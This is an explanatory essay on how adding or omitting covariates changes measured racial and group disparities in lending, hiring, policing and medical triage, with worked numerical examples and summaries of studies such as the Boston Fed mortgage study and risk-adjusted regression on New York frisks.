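# When more information makes a model fairer, and when it hides unfairness

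## Two models and three measures of unfairness

Banks, employers, courts and hospitals base many of their decisions about people on predictions, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan or whether a patient can safely wait. A formula, a person or an AI system may make the prediction, using recorded facts such as income, address or medical history. When the results differ by race or sex, people argue about which facts the decision-maker should have used, and which facts a critic should allow for before calling the difference unfair. Adding a fact can replace a guess based on someone's group with knowledge of that person, but it can also bring the effects of past injustice into the decision and make the result look justified.

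A *protected attribute* is a group membership, such as race or sex, where unequal treatment based on it is morally or legally suspect. A *covariate* is any other recorded fact about a person that a model uses. *Conditioning* on a variable means comparing only people with the same value of that variable, for instance men with women of the same age.

### A lender that decides by area

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B, and the two groups repay loans equally often. The lender approves 80% of applicants from the north of the city and 40% from the south, picks by lottery within each area, and ignores group. Group A has 800 applicants in the north and 200 in the south, and group B has the reverse. So the lender approves 640 northerners and 80 southerners from group A, which is 72%. From group B it approves 160 northerners and 320 southerners, which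 is 48%, or 24 percentage points lower.

Once we condition on area, the gap disappears. The lender approved 80% of each group in the north and 40% of each group in the south, so it can truthfully tell its critics that the whole difference comes from where people live.

The strength of that reply depends on how repayment varies across the city, and the approval figures don't measure repayment. Below are three possibilities, the last of which drops the assumption that the groups repay equally often.

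| Share who would repay | A, north | A, south | B, north | B, south | All of A | All of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area makes no difference | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Area matters, groups equal overall | 65% | 40% | 80% | 55% | 60% | 60% |
| Area matters, groups unequal overall | 80% | 40% | 80% | 40% | 72% | 48% |

In the top row, area makes no difference to repayment, so the lender has no good reason to turn southerners away, and doing so hurts group B most. In the middle row, area does predict repayment, since northerners in each group repay 25 points more often than southerners. But within each area group B repays 15 points more often than group A, so equal approval rates there are unfair to group B. In the bottom row, people who are equally likely to repay are treated the same, and the 24-point gap comes from a difference in repayment. The approval figures are identical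 in all three rows, and so is the result of conditioning on area.

Auditors face the same difficulty in practice. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, point out that an analyst could reasonably leave zip code out of a test for bias because residential segregation makes it a stand-in for race. Another could reasonably include it as legitimate information about the borrower.

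### The model that decides and the model that checks

The lender's rule is a *decision model*: the rule, person or AI system that scores people or decides about them. The mortgage-pricing algorithm that *Big Data and Discrimination* describes is a typical one. Its input is a record of past defaults, and its output is a function from traits such as income and credit score to a probability of default. An *audit regression* is a statistical model that someone fits afterwards to test whether decisions differ by group. For the lender it might be

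approved = a + b × (belongs to group A) + c × (lives in the north).

With area left out, b is 24 points. With area in, b is zero and c is 40 points. (The drop equals the 40-point effect of area times the 60-point difference in how many of each group live in the north, which is the standard formula for omitted-variable bias at work.)

Adding a variable has different effects in the two models. If the lender had begun with a lottery that approved 60% of everyone, each group would have had 600 loans, with no gap between them. Adding area to the decision model keeps the total at 1,200 loans but moves 120 of them from group B to group A, which creates a 24-point gap. Adding area to the audit regression only changes which people the analyst compares, so the gap disappears from the results even though no loans have moved.

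Jung and colleagues call regression the most popular way to separate discrimination from differences in who applies, and count hundreds of studies that use it, in fields from education to medicine. Analysts often read a disparity that remains after adding controls as evidence of discrimination. It is riskier to infer that there was no discrimination when the disparity disappears. Jung and colleagues cite redlining, the historical practice of denying mortgages and federal loan insurance to borrowers from minority neighbourhoods. An auditor who controlled for neighbourhood would find no racial discrimination, because lenders used neighbourhood to discriminate by race.

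### Three measures

The 24 points are a *raw gap*, the difference between groups in average score or decision rate with nothing held fixed. The *direct weight on group* is how much the decision changes with group membership when every other input is the same. It is zero for the area rule because the lender ignores group. The *gap at equal qualification* is the difference in treatment between members of two groups who are equally qualified by a stated standard, called the *reference qualification*.

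Adding a single variable can move these measures in different directions. For example, a lender might at first know only each applicant's group, and approve 65% of group A and 55% of group B by lottery. It then learns each applicant's area, stops using group and adopts the 80/40 rule. The table shows group A's advantage in percentage points, with the chance of repaying as the reference qualification.

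| Measure | Group only | Area rule, if area makes no difference to repayment | Area rule, if 80% of northerners and 40% of southerners repay in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | 10 | 24 | 24 |
| Direct weight on group | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap at equal chance of repaying | 10 | 24 | 0 |

A lawyer who cares only about explicit use of race would call the change an improvement in both cases, while a community group that counts loans would call it a setback in both. Someone who wants equal treatment for equal risks would need the repayment figures before judging the change in either case.

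The zero gap in the table's last column depends on comparing people with the same chance of repaying. Among people who would in fact repay, the lender approves about 76% in group A and 53% in group B, a gap of about 22 points. The gap arises because two-thirds of group B's repayers live in the south, and the lender treats them like other southerners.

The formal basis for the three measures comes from economics. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) calls the direct weight on group "direct discrimination" and the gap at equal qualification "total discrimination". The rest of the total is "systemic" discrimination, which arises when decisions elsewhere have shaped the information or abilities that the present decision-maker sees. Researchers choose the reference qualification, and most of the interesting choices lie between two extremes. Total discrimination includes only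 direct discrimination if the reference is everything the decision-maker observes apart from group, and it equals the raw gap if the reference is a constant, so that everyone counts as equally qualified.

Bohren and colleagues illustrate the choice with three imaginary economists who study whether doctors recommend cancer screening equally to Black and white patients. The first gives doctors identical files for both groups and finds that white patients are somewhat less likely to get a recommendation. The second holds fixed what patients tell the nurse who writes the file, and finds that white patients are slightly more likely to get one, because nurses record white patients' histories in more serious language. The third compares patients with the same underlying cancer status and finds that white patients are far more likely to get one, largely because Black patients less often know their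 parents' medical history. All three results are correct, but they differ in how much of the process before the doctor's decision each economist holds fixed.

The measures also gave different results when Bohren and colleagues asked hiring managers to rate résumés for entry-level jobs. One set had distinctively white names, and a second had distinctively Black names with the same spread of work experience. A third set had Black names and the more limited experience that Black applicants would have after facing the hiring discrimination measured in an earlier field study. The difference in ratings between the first two sets was small and statistically insignificant, so the managers put little direct weight on race. But they rated the third set about 20% of a standard deviation below the first, even though they knew about the earlier study and how the difference in experience had arisen. An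 audit that controlled for work experience would have found almost no racial disparity in their ratings.

### Two theses about adding facts

Some scholars argue that decision-makers who have more relevant facts about individuals rely less on guesses about groups. Strahilevitz (2008), in *Privacy versus Antidiscrimination*, argues for publishing more about individuals, including their criminal records. An employer who wants to avoid ex-offenders but cannot look up convictions may judge applicants by race and sex instead, and so reject law-abiding Black men. Strahilevitz relies mainly on a survey by the economists Holzer, Raphael and Stoll, in which 24% of employers who ran criminal background checks had most recently hired a Black worker, compared with 14.8% of those who ran none. The difference is suggestive, but employers who choose to run checks may differ from the rest in other ways. Strahilevitz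 also reports that two papers using nearly the same data reached opposite conclusions about open records.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) make the argument mathematically in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*. They assume that an applicant's true qualification depends on a set of features and not on group, but that fewer members of the disadvantaged group have the features that produce high values. They then simplify the scoring rule by dropping some features and giving applicants who match on the rest the same average score. Their example is a college that stops reading admissions essays. Disadvantaged students who write well lose a way to show it. If strong essays are also rarer in their group, group membership now carries information about the unread essay, so a college that wants the best students has a reason to count membership against them, which it didn't have when it read the essays.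 Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that this happens under every non-trivial simplification of this kind, and that some more complex rule always does better on both accuracy and the share of disadvantaged applicants admitted. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular extra variable will help.

*Better Together* (2025) reports similar evidence from a field experiment in child protection. Giving workers an algorithmic tool reduced harm most for historically disadvantaged groups, and in most comparisons the estimates rule out an increase in disparities by ethnicity, gender or socioeconomic status.

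The opposing school holds that more facts bring in proxies, variables that stand in for the protected attribute, and make them look neutral. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, describes how this happens without any bad motive. When a bank withholds race from its algorithm, the algorithm picks up other traits that contain much of the same predictive information, because race is correlated with repayment. If the law forbids those traits, the algorithm will pick up the next best ones. Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, add that if discrimination makes it harder for people to pay their bills, their late payments enter the credit score as objective signs of unreliability. A more detailed payment history would then record the effects of discrimination more precisely.

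I would be a mistake to treat these as rival predictions about the same variable.

Using criminal records in hiring can have both effects at once. It spares applicants without a record from a guess based on race, but where police have stopped and charged Black people more readily, it also brings the effects of that policing into the hiring decision. The two schools' main disagreement is over how often the recorded facts are unbiased enough for the first effect to outweigh the second. In *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, Barocas (2019) sees no obvious way to determine when an attribute is relevant enough to justify its use despite a high correlation with a protected one.

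### Laundering

*Laundering* means making an unfair disparity look neutral or explained by adding a variable, while its unfair cause remains. Whether the cause is unfair is a moral judgement that calculation cannot settle. If area has no bearing on repayment, an audit that conditions on area launders the lender's 24-point gap. If southerners of both groups repay half as often, many people would say the same audit explains the gap. Someone who traces the south's poverty to earlier discrimination against group B might still call it laundering. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* makes the related argument that what counts as a proxy for race is a normative and political question that econometric techniques alone cannot resolve.

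The word "laundering" has been applied to algorithms since at least March 2014, when Citron and Pasquale warned that scoring systems could "launder biased and arbitrary data into powerfully stigmatizing scores", and that credit bureaus "may be laundering discrimination into black-boxed scores". The "may" is important because the formulas were secret, and Citron and Pasquale's evidence was that disadvantaged groups had lower scores, a raw gap that fits either thesis.

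Two years later, the programmer Ceglowski (2016) put the idea in a catchier form in *Machine learning is like money laundering for bias*, telling a panel in Berkeley that machine learning gives the status quo "the aura of logical inevitability". Rubel, Castro and Pham took up the phrase in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* and found it underexplained. Money launderers mix illicit cash with legitimate income until nobody can see where it came from. Rubel and colleagues argue that a decision-maker hides responsibility in a similar way when it hands part of a decision to a system, presents the system as neutral or reliable, and then fails to account properly for the result. Their charge is against a person or an institution, but a disparity can pass through a variable and come out looking neutral even when nobody meant to hide anything.

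The most recent use of the word, in *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026), concerns language models. Wang and colleagues had teams of AI agents assess 120 real emergency cases in versions that differed only in the patient's stated race. Across five model families and four ways of organising the team, the final decision on average gave the Black version more urgent care than the white one. The differences were small, at most 0.069 of a level on a five-level urgency scale, but 57 of 60 runs showed a gap in this direction and the other three showed none. Removing every demographic word from the input to the final step did not change the gap, because the agents had already encoded race in ordinary clinical numbers such as urgency levels and test orders. The final step used only those numbers, so it put no direct weight on race, even though race affected the system's decisions. The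 researchers could detect this only by running the whole system once on each version of a patient and comparing the final decisions.

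## Omitted variables: how a gap changes when a covariate is added

When the analyst in the lender example added area to the audit regression, the 24-point gap fell to zero. Simple algebra gives the size of that fall and shows when adding a covariate will make a gap larger.

### The formula

Suppose an analyst has one outcome, two groups and one covariate, and fits the audit regression by least squares, the standard method. The version with the covariate, which economists call the long regression, is

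outcome = a + b × (belongs to group A) + c × covariate + error.

The coefficient b is group A's advantage over members of group B with the same value of the covariate, and c is the change in the outcome for each extra unit of the covariate within a group. The groups may also differ in how much of the covariate they have:

covariate = m + d × (belongs to group A) + remainder.

Here m is group B's average, and d is group A's average minus group B's. Putting the second equation into the first gives

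outcome = (a + c × m) + (b + c × d) × (belongs to group A) + (error + c × remainder).

Least squares makes the error and the remainder uncorrelated with group. So the short regression, which omits the covariate, must have b + c × d as its coefficient on group:

short coefficient = long coefficient + (effect of the covariate) × (group difference in the covariate).

"Effect" here means only the slope c. The equation is arithmetic, so it holds even if the covariate causes nothing. If both regressions include other controls, c and d describe people who are alike on those controls.

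Suppose lenders' approval rate is 20 percentage points higher for group A than for group B. Each unit of some credit measure adds 10 points to the probability of approval, and group A averages 1.5 units more. The credit measure then accounts for 10 × 1.5 = 15 points of the gap, leaving a 5-point gap between applicants from the two groups with the same credit.

Adding a covariate can also widen the gap. Suppose group B earns 8% less than group A even though its members average one more year of training, and each year of training raises pay by about 8%. Now d is −1, so the short gap of 8 equals the long gap minus 8, and the long gap is 16. Group B's extra training offsets half of its disadvantage, which comparing average pay would not reveal.

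If the analyst should have included the covariate, the term c × d is the omitted-variable bias. Jung and colleagues give the example of loan officers who consider payment history, which is missing from the analyst's data. If payment history is correlated with race, the regression can suggest discrimination where there is none.

### Mortgage denials

American mortgage lenders made this argument in 1991, when the government first released data on each applicant's race and the outcome of the application. The data, collected under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, showed that lenders turned down Black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as white ones. Lenders replied that the data left out credit histories, loan-to-value ratios (the size of the loan relative to the value of the home) and other factors they considered.

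The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston tried to collect the missing variables for *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Browne and colleagues, 1992). It asked 131 lenders for 38 more facts about every Black or Hispanic applicant in 1990 and a random sample of white applicants. The final sample had 3,062 applications. Lenders denied 28.1% of the 722 from Black and Hispanic applicants and 10.3% of the 2,340 from white applicants, a gap of about 18 percentage points.

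The main regression controlled for housing costs and total debt payments relative to income, wealth, three kinds of credit history, the risk of unemployment, self-employment, the loan-to-value ratio, refusal of mortgage insurance, the type of building and a measure of neighbourhood risk. Munnell and colleagues estimated that minority applicants with the same characteristics as white applicants would be denied 17% of the time, compared with 11% for white applicants. This gap of 6 points was about two-thirds smaller than the gap without controls. The Wilson Quarterly's *Race and Real Estate* gives the adjusted rates in the revised 1996 article as 28% and 20%, a gap of 8 points.

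The formula helps explain which controls mattered, although it is only approximate here because the researchers used logistic regression, which models the odds of denial. Approved white applicants had a median net wealth of $93,000, compared with $39,000 for approved minority applicants, but wealth had no significant effect on denials, so this difference explained little of the gap. Debt payments had a strong effect on denials but differed little between the groups, since minority applicants had lower incomes and bought cheaper homes. Credit history mattered because minority applicants more often had a poor record, and a public record of credit problems, such as a bankruptcy, roughly doubled the chance of denial.

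Lenders approved 97% of minority applicants with unblemished credentials. But fewer than 20% of all applicants had unblemished credentials, and lenders had wide discretion over the rest. Munnell and colleagues concluded that lenders were more willing to overlook flaws in white applicants' credentials.

In 1995, Browne and Tootell replied to the study's many criticisms. The most persistent was that if lenders held minority applicants to a higher standard, approved minority borrowers should default less often than white borrowers, but foreclosure rates in white and minority neighbourhoods looked similar. Browne and Tootell answered with a hypothetical example in which lenders accept white applicants with up to a 5% risk of default but minority applicants only up to 4%. If fewer minority applicants have very low risks, approved minority borrowers can still default slightly more often on average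 (2.4% against 2.3%).

Others said variables were still missing. Browne and Tootell tested two that critics had added from the Boston data. Controlling for whether the lender had been unable to verify some information lowered the race coefficient from 0.62 to 0.57 on the logistic scale. Controlling for whether the applicant's credit history met the lender's guidelines lowered it to 0.47, which was still statistically significant. Browne and Tootell distrusted the second variable because lenders had reported it after deciding on the loan, and had marked some rejected applicants with almost no credit problems as failing the guidelines.

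A third group of critics argued that the loan-to-value ratio is partly a result of the lender's decision, because an applicant who is about to be turned down may negotiate by offering a larger down payment. Browne and Tootell doubted that many people could do this, since recent home buyers nationwide had median liquid assets of only $1,036. Race also remained significant when they replaced the ratio with a value predicted from other variables.

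Economists still disagreed about the same data. Harrison (1998), in a paper also titled *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, argued that the original statistical methods were invalid and that a correct analysis found no significant evidence of discrimination. Ladd (1998), in *Evidence on Discrimination in Mortgage Lending*, thought the study showed quite clearly that lenders discriminate in the legal sense. A reanalysis in the US housing department's report *What We Know About Mortgage Lending Discrimination in America* also found that the critics' objections to the data and statistics could not explain the gap.

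Better data became available in 2018, when the government began requiring most lenders to report credit scores, debt ratios and loan-to-value ratios. They also had to report the recommendations of automated underwriting systems, programs that assess applications without using race or neighbourhood. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, analysed nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. The table shows how much higher denial rates were for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white applicants, in percentage points.

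| Controls | Black applicants | Hispanic applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 3.1 |
| Automated recommendation | 4.3 | 2 |
| Automated recommendation, credit score, debt and loan-to-value ratios, income, loan size, lender, place and month | 2 | 1 |

Black applicants' credit scores were about 40 points lower on average, which accounts for some of the fall in the gap. Bhutta and colleagues compare the remaining gap of 2 percentage points with the 8 in the published Boston study, and attribute the improvement mainly to better compliance with fair-lending law. The Boston study covered only one city, while theirs covered the whole country, but both had unusually detailed information about applicants.

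### Test scores, schooling and wages

The choice of covariate has mattered even more in research on wages. In *The Role of Premarket Factors in Black-White Wage Differences*, Neal and Johnson (1996) used a survey whose respondents had taken the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), which the US military uses to screen recruits. They kept only people born after 1961, who were 18 or younger when they took the test. Few had started full-time work, so discrimination by employers could not have affected their scores directly. Neal and Johnson then compared the respondents' hourly wages in 1990 and 1991, when they were in their late twenties. The table converts the estimates into percentages.

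| Held fixed | Black men compared with white men | Black women compared with white women |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 22% less | 17% less |
| Age and years of schooling | 18% less | 14% less |
| Age and test score | 7% less | 4% more |

The difference in the bottom row for women is not statistically significant. Neal and Johnson also place less weight on the results for women, because employed women may not have been typical of all women in their group.

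The formula closely reproduces the results for men. In Neal and Johnson's log units, the raw gap was 0.244. One standard deviation on the test raised wages by 0.172, and Black men scored about one standard deviation lower on average, so the test accounts for about 0.172 of the gap and leaves 0.072. When the test was left out, a year of schooling raised wages by 0.061. The groups differed by about three-quarters of a year, so schooling accounts for less than 0.05.

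Lang and Manove (2011), in *Education and Labor Market Discrimination*, found that adding schooling to a regression that already includes the test score brings back a substantial wage gap. The reason is the same as in the training example. Black students get less schooling than white students overall, but more than white students with the same test score. An earlier version of the paper, Lang and Manove (2006), puts the difference at the same score at about 1.2 years for men. If a year of schooling raised wages by 5% among men with the same score, adding schooling would widen the gap by about 6 percentage points.

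Neal and Johnson had also tried adding schooling, which made little difference. Their six estimates for men ranged from 0.054 to 0.093, with a median of 0.075. One likely reason is that Black students in their data completed only about half a year more schooling after the test than white students with the same score. Lang and Manove counted all schooling up to about 2000 and used wages from 1996 to 2000, when the men were older.

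The two pairs of economists also disagree about which comparison is right. Neal and Johnson want to measure everything that happens to equally skilled teenagers after they leave school. If people choose their education partly in response to discrimination, controlling for education would remove some of what they want to measure. Lang and Manove think employers find it harder to judge the ability of Black workers with little education, which gives Black students a reason to stay in school longer to prove themselves. If so, a Black worker who needs an extra year of college to earn the same as a white worker with the same score is at a disadvantage, and the regression without schooling doesn't measure that disadvantage. But their theory also implies that Black men should earn more than white men with the same score, because they have more education, and they don't. Lang and Manove accept that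 missing variables or discrimination could explain this discrepancy.

### Badly measured covariates

Adding schooling reduced the wage gap less than adding the test score did, partly because years of schooling are a poor measure of skill. Neal and Johnson point out that years of schooling measure an input to skill, and that Black children scored lower on achievement tests than white children in the same grade. Two people with 12 years of schooling may therefore differ in skill, and such differences may be related to race.

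Even purely random measurement error makes a control adjust too little. In the approval example, suppose the analyst has a noisy version of the credit measure, and only 60% of its variation within each group is real. The noise lowers the estimated effect of credit on approval from 0.10 to 0.06 per unit. Random errors average out across a group, so the group averages still differ by 1.5 units. The regression therefore attributes 9 points of the gap to credit instead of 15, and the remaining gap is 11 points instead of 5. In general, if a share r of the within-group variation is real, an error of (1 − r) × c × d remains in the adjusted gap. If the correct adjustment would widen the gap, as in the training example, the noisy control widens it too little.

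This matters only if the decision-maker had better information than the analyst. If the lender saw only the noisy score, that score is the right control for estimating how much weight the lender put directly on group membership. The score may still be a poor measure of who will repay, but that is a separate problem.

Analysts sometimes have to guess the protected attribute too. Outside mortgage lending, US law generally bars creditors from recording an applicant's race, so auditors often infer it from surname and address. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, show that each inferred group is then a mixture of the true groups. If 10% of the people in each of two inferred groups belong to the other, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 8. The paper also finds that the errors can exaggerate a disparity. In its data on car insurance in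 North Carolina, errors about race varied with an area's racial and economic make-up, and were still correlated with prices even with controls added.

### When the gap stops moving

Researchers often check a result by adding more controls, and are reassured when the gap stays the same. Munnell and colleagues estimated many versions of their regression and got nearly the same race coefficient each time. They recognised that this did not rule out a missing variable, but argued that they had included everything lenders, underwriters and examiners had told them was important, and that their model predicted denials well. It predicted a denial rate of 10.6% for applicants with low debts, where the actual rate was 9.9%, and 32.3% for those with high debts, where the actual rate was 38.8%.

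The first argument is stronger because a model can predict well overall and still omit a variable that accounts for a few points of the gap. A variable with a modest effect on the outcome can account for that much if the groups differ widely on it.

The formula shows why a gap that stays the same as covariates are added proves little about covariates the analyst doesn't have. Each covariate changes the gap by its own effect times its own group difference, so adding one doesn't show how another would change it. If the gap is 5 points, adding four more measures of income may leave it at 5 because the regression already controls for income. Adding a measure of savings could still remove the gap entirely if each unit of savings raised approval by 5 points and members of group A had one unit more than otherwise similar members of group B.

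In the mortgage data, Bhutta and colleagues found that the information available before 2018, such as income and loan amount, explained little of the gap in denial rates. An analyst with only those variables could have controlled for them all, seen the gap barely change and concluded that it was robust. But the newer variables helped explain more than three-quarters of the gap between Black and white applicants.

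Bhutta and colleagues also looked for risk factors that were still missing from their data. The automated systems don't use race, but they use some facts the researchers couldn't see, such as cash reserves. Among applicants who looked the same in the data, the systems were 1.5 percentage points less likely to recommend approving Black applicants than white ones, so the two groups must have differed in something that wasn't in the data. For Hispanic and Asian applicants, the difference was close to zero.

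The researchers then ranked the 100 largest lenders by how strictly they treated white applicants. The strictest lenders had the largest unexplained gaps for all three minority groups, while the most lenient had almost none. Bhutta and colleagues infer that strict standards on unrecorded risk factors explain at least part of the remaining gaps. That is plausible, but some of those factors may depend on how lenders treat applicants. For example, an application may be incomplete because the lender gave less help with it. Lenders often attributed the unexplained denials to incomplete applications or problems verifying information, and the researchers found separate survey evidence that minority borrowers received poorer service.

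When analysts can't measure a missing variable, they can still calculate how strong it would have to be to explain the gap. Jung and colleagues recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the disparity under different assumptions about an unmeasured factor. To explain a 5-point gap, the factor's effect on the outcome multiplied by its average difference between groups must equal 5 points. Analysts can compare that with the variables they do have, but they must still use their knowledge of lending or hiring to judge whether such a factor is likely.

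### From a smaller gap to less discrimination

People often argue that because a gap shrank when an analyst added controls, there was less discrimination than it first appeared. With the figures from the approval example, the argument has these steps:

1. Lenders approve group A 20 points more often than group B.
2. Among people with the same credit measure, the difference is 5 points.
3. The other 15 points equal the effect of the credit measure times the group difference in it.
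4. **Those 15 points are not discrimination.**
5. So discrimination accounts for at most 5 of the 20 points.

The data establish the first two steps, and the third follows from the formula. The fourth step can't be derived from the formula because it requires that lenders have a good reason to give the credit measure as much weight as they do, and that the group difference in credit doesn't come from unfair treatment that the audit was meant to count. If the covariate were area, and area had no bearing on repayment, the arithmetic would be identical but the fourth step would be false.

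How hard the fourth step is to defend depends on the analyst's measure of unfairness. Bhutta and colleagues study only whether lenders treat applicants with the same risk factors differently by race, which is close to the direct weight on group. They acknowledge that discrimination elsewhere, such as in the labour market, may have caused some of the differences in risk. Neal and Johnson likewise say that the test score separates what happens to people before they start work from what happens afterwards, and they trace part of the difference in scores to family background and schools. Carneiro, Heckman and Masterov (2003), in *Labor Market Discrimination and Racial Differences in Premarket Factors*, discuss the objection that the score does not cleanly separate the two, because Black children and their parents may expect employers to reward their skills unfairly. If so, they may put less into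 acquiring those skills, and employer discrimination would lower test scores before anyone applies for a job.

The "at most" in the last step also requires that the analyst hasn't left out a variable on which group B has the advantage. Schooling was one such variable, since Black men had more of it than white men with the same test scores.

Munnell and colleagues encountered the problem with the fourth step in their own data. They controlled for whether a private insurer had refused to insure the mortgage, because they did not want to blame lenders for insurers' decisions. When they examined those refusals separately, race appeared to affect them. The effect disappeared once they controlled for the neighbourhood's racial composition, but that clears the insurers only if the insurers had a legitimate reason to treat applicants differently based on their neighbours' race.

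## Included variables: controls that hide a disparity

If the Boston mortgage insurers had no good reason to consider their customers' neighbours, controlling for the neighbourhood's racial composition hid a disparity instead of explaining it. Ian Ayres, a professor at Yale Law School, named this problem *included-variable bias* in papers from 2005 and 2010. It occurs when an audit understates a disparity because it controls for a variable that does not justify the decision.

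### The diploma at Duke Power

Ayres's example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. In 1955 the company began requiring a high-school diploma for promotion, which made far fewer Black employees eligible. The Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and ruled against the requirement, even though it found no intent to discriminate. Lawyers use the term *disparate impact* for the harm a neutral-looking rule does to a group without justification.

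If an analyst had tested the company for bias with a regression that controlled for the diploma, the racial gap would probably have shrunk. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) quotes Ayres's argument that the smaller gap would not have been a defence, because the complaint was about the diploma rule itself.

Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues present a simple model of this case in *Supporting Information for Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*. The company promotes nobody without a diploma. Among those who have one, the chance of promotion rises evenly with experience, from zero for the newest employee to 100% for the longest-serving, and experience is unrelated to race. Diploma holders have a 50% chance on average, so if 70% of white employees and 30% of Black employees have diplomas, the company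 promotes 35% of its white employees and 15% of its Black employees. The gap averages 20 percentage points among people with the same experience, but is zero among those who also have the same diploma status.

The omitted-variable formula gives the same 20 points. It multiplies the diploma's average effect on the chance of promotion, 50 percentage points, by the 40-point difference between the groups in the share of people who have one (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2). Whether the analyst should control for the diploma depends on whether the company was entitled to ask for it.

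The regression with the diploma correctly shows that the company put no direct weight on race. Jung and colleagues point out that the same thing happens when auditors examine algorithms in lending, medicine and criminal justice, which rarely take race as an input. A "kitchen sink" regression, which controls for everything available, will correctly show that race had no direct effect on the algorithm's decisions, but it will miss any harm that comes through the inputs.

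Ayres also found the problem in a study of traffic stops in Los Angeles, according to Hutchins, in *Ayres uncovers hidden bias in racial stats*, a report of a talk at Harvard. The police department's analysts had found that officers were 51% more likely to ask Black people for permission to search them than white people, and 4% more likely to ask Hispanic people, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Their controls included the officer's age, sex, complaints and commendations. Ayres thought nothing justified these controls, and without them the figures rose to 76% and 16%, both for search requests. (Hutchins gives the second set of figures in a different order from the first, but this pairing fits the fourfold rise that the article describes for Hispanic people.)

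An officer's record may well affect who gets searched. But if a department sends its most search-prone officers to Black neighbourhoods, comparing only people stopped by similar officers removes the effect of those assignments from the measured racial gap in searches. If the department replies that those neighbourhoods have more crime, the analyst should measure crime directly, since an officer's age or complaint history doesn't justify searching anyone.

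### Capping a coefficient

Most covariates are neither as irrelevant as the diploma nor fully justified. Ayres suggested keeping these covariates in the regression but capping each one's coefficient at a level the decision-maker can justify. His example was car loans made without full documentation of the applicant, known as "no doc" loans. They may cost more to arrange, so a lender has some reason to charge more for them. But the extra charge in his data was more than three times a reasonable estimate of the extra cost.

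Suppose group B pays $200 more per loan than group A on average. A no-doc loan costs the lender an extra $100, but the lender charges an extra $300 for it, and 60% of group B's loans are no-doc compared with 20% of group A's. An ordinary control for no-doc loans takes $300 × 0.4 = $120 off the gap and leaves $80. Capping the coefficient at the lender's extra cost of $100 takes off only $40 and leaves $160. The $80 difference between the two results comes from overcharging for a kind of loan that group B uses more.

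The cap is hard to set. Experts in car finance can estimate the cost of missing paperwork, but it is much less clear how many points of approval a lender may justifiably deduct for a gap in employment. The right cap for one covariate also depends on which others are in the regression, because covariates such as income and credit history partly contain the same information. Jung and colleagues think specific limits are hard to determine and defend in practice, and Hutchins describes an audience that liked Ayres's proposals but doubted that anyone could apply them straightforwardly.

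### Comparing people at equal risk

Jung and colleagues' own method, *risk-adjusted regression*, uses data on outcomes to decide how much each covariate should count. It has three steps:

1. The analyst uses all the available covariates, including possible proxies, to predict the outcome that the decision-maker cares about, such as whether a borrower will default. The prediction is the person's estimated risk.
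2. The analyst fits an audit regression with only group and estimated risk as inputs: decision = a + b × (belongs to group B) + c × risk.
3. The analyst works out how much b could change if the risk estimates were wrong by a given amount.

The coefficient b is a gap at equal qualification, where qualification means estimated risk. A covariate can reduce this gap only if it predicts the outcome. If a diploma doesn't predict job performance, the first step gives it no weight, so the second step compares people with diplomas to people without them. For the lender that decided by area, the method would show the whole 24-point gap if area didn't affect repayment, and no gap if repayment depended on area alone.

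The first step can include the protected attribute itself. The 2019 version of the paper by Jung and colleagues gives the example that women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records. A model that ignores sex therefore overstates women's risk, so a judge who correctly treated women as lower-risk would appear to favour them over equally risky men.

Other researchers compare people who had the same outcome, such as everyone who would repay. Jung and colleagues reject this because it can make a decision-maker look biased for treating equal risks equally. For example, even when the area lender approved equally risky people at the same rate, there was a 22-point gap among those who would repay. Nobody can know the outcome when making the decision, which is a good reason to judge the decision-maker by the risk. But comparing people by outcome may matter more to a reliable borrower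 whom the lender turned down because of where they live.

### Frisks in New York

Jung and colleagues tried the method on 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. American police may frisk someone they have stopped, by patting down their outer clothing, if they believe the person has a weapon. Frisks are a good test case because they have one clear purpose and the officer either finds a weapon or doesn't. After each stop, officers filled in a standard form with the time, place, suspected crime and reasons for the stop.

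The researchers used records of people frisked in 2008 and 2009 to train a model to predict from the forms who had a weapon. They then used the model to estimate that risk for each of the roughly 1.2 million stops in 2010 and 2011. The table compares Black and Hispanic pedestrians with white ones. The 2019 version reports the gap as a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of a frisk divided by the chance of no frisk. The 2026 version uses percentage points.

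| Held fixed | Gap in frisk rates (2026) | Ratio of odds (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 to 14 points | about 1.7 |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | 3 to 4 points | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk of carrying a weapon | about 15 points | about 2 |

Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black ones and 58% of the Hispanic ones. Controlling for all available variables removes most of that gap, while controlling only for risk makes it slightly larger. The gap grows because the white pedestrians were more likely to have weapons. Jung and colleagues estimate that 2.7% of them did, compared with 1.5% of Black and 1.7% of Hispanic pedestrians. If officers had been responding only to risk, they would have frisked white pedestrians more often than Black or Hispanic ones.

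One of the controls that hid the gap was a box on the form for "furtive movements", which was correlated with race but was a poor predictor of whether someone had a weapon. Suppose officers tick the box for 50% of group B and 30% of group A, and frisk people 40 percentage points more often when they tick it. The ordinary regression then attributes 40 × 0.2 = 8 points of the gap to furtive movements. If people with the box ticked are no more likely to have a weapon, the risk model gives it no weight, and those 8 points stay in the gap.

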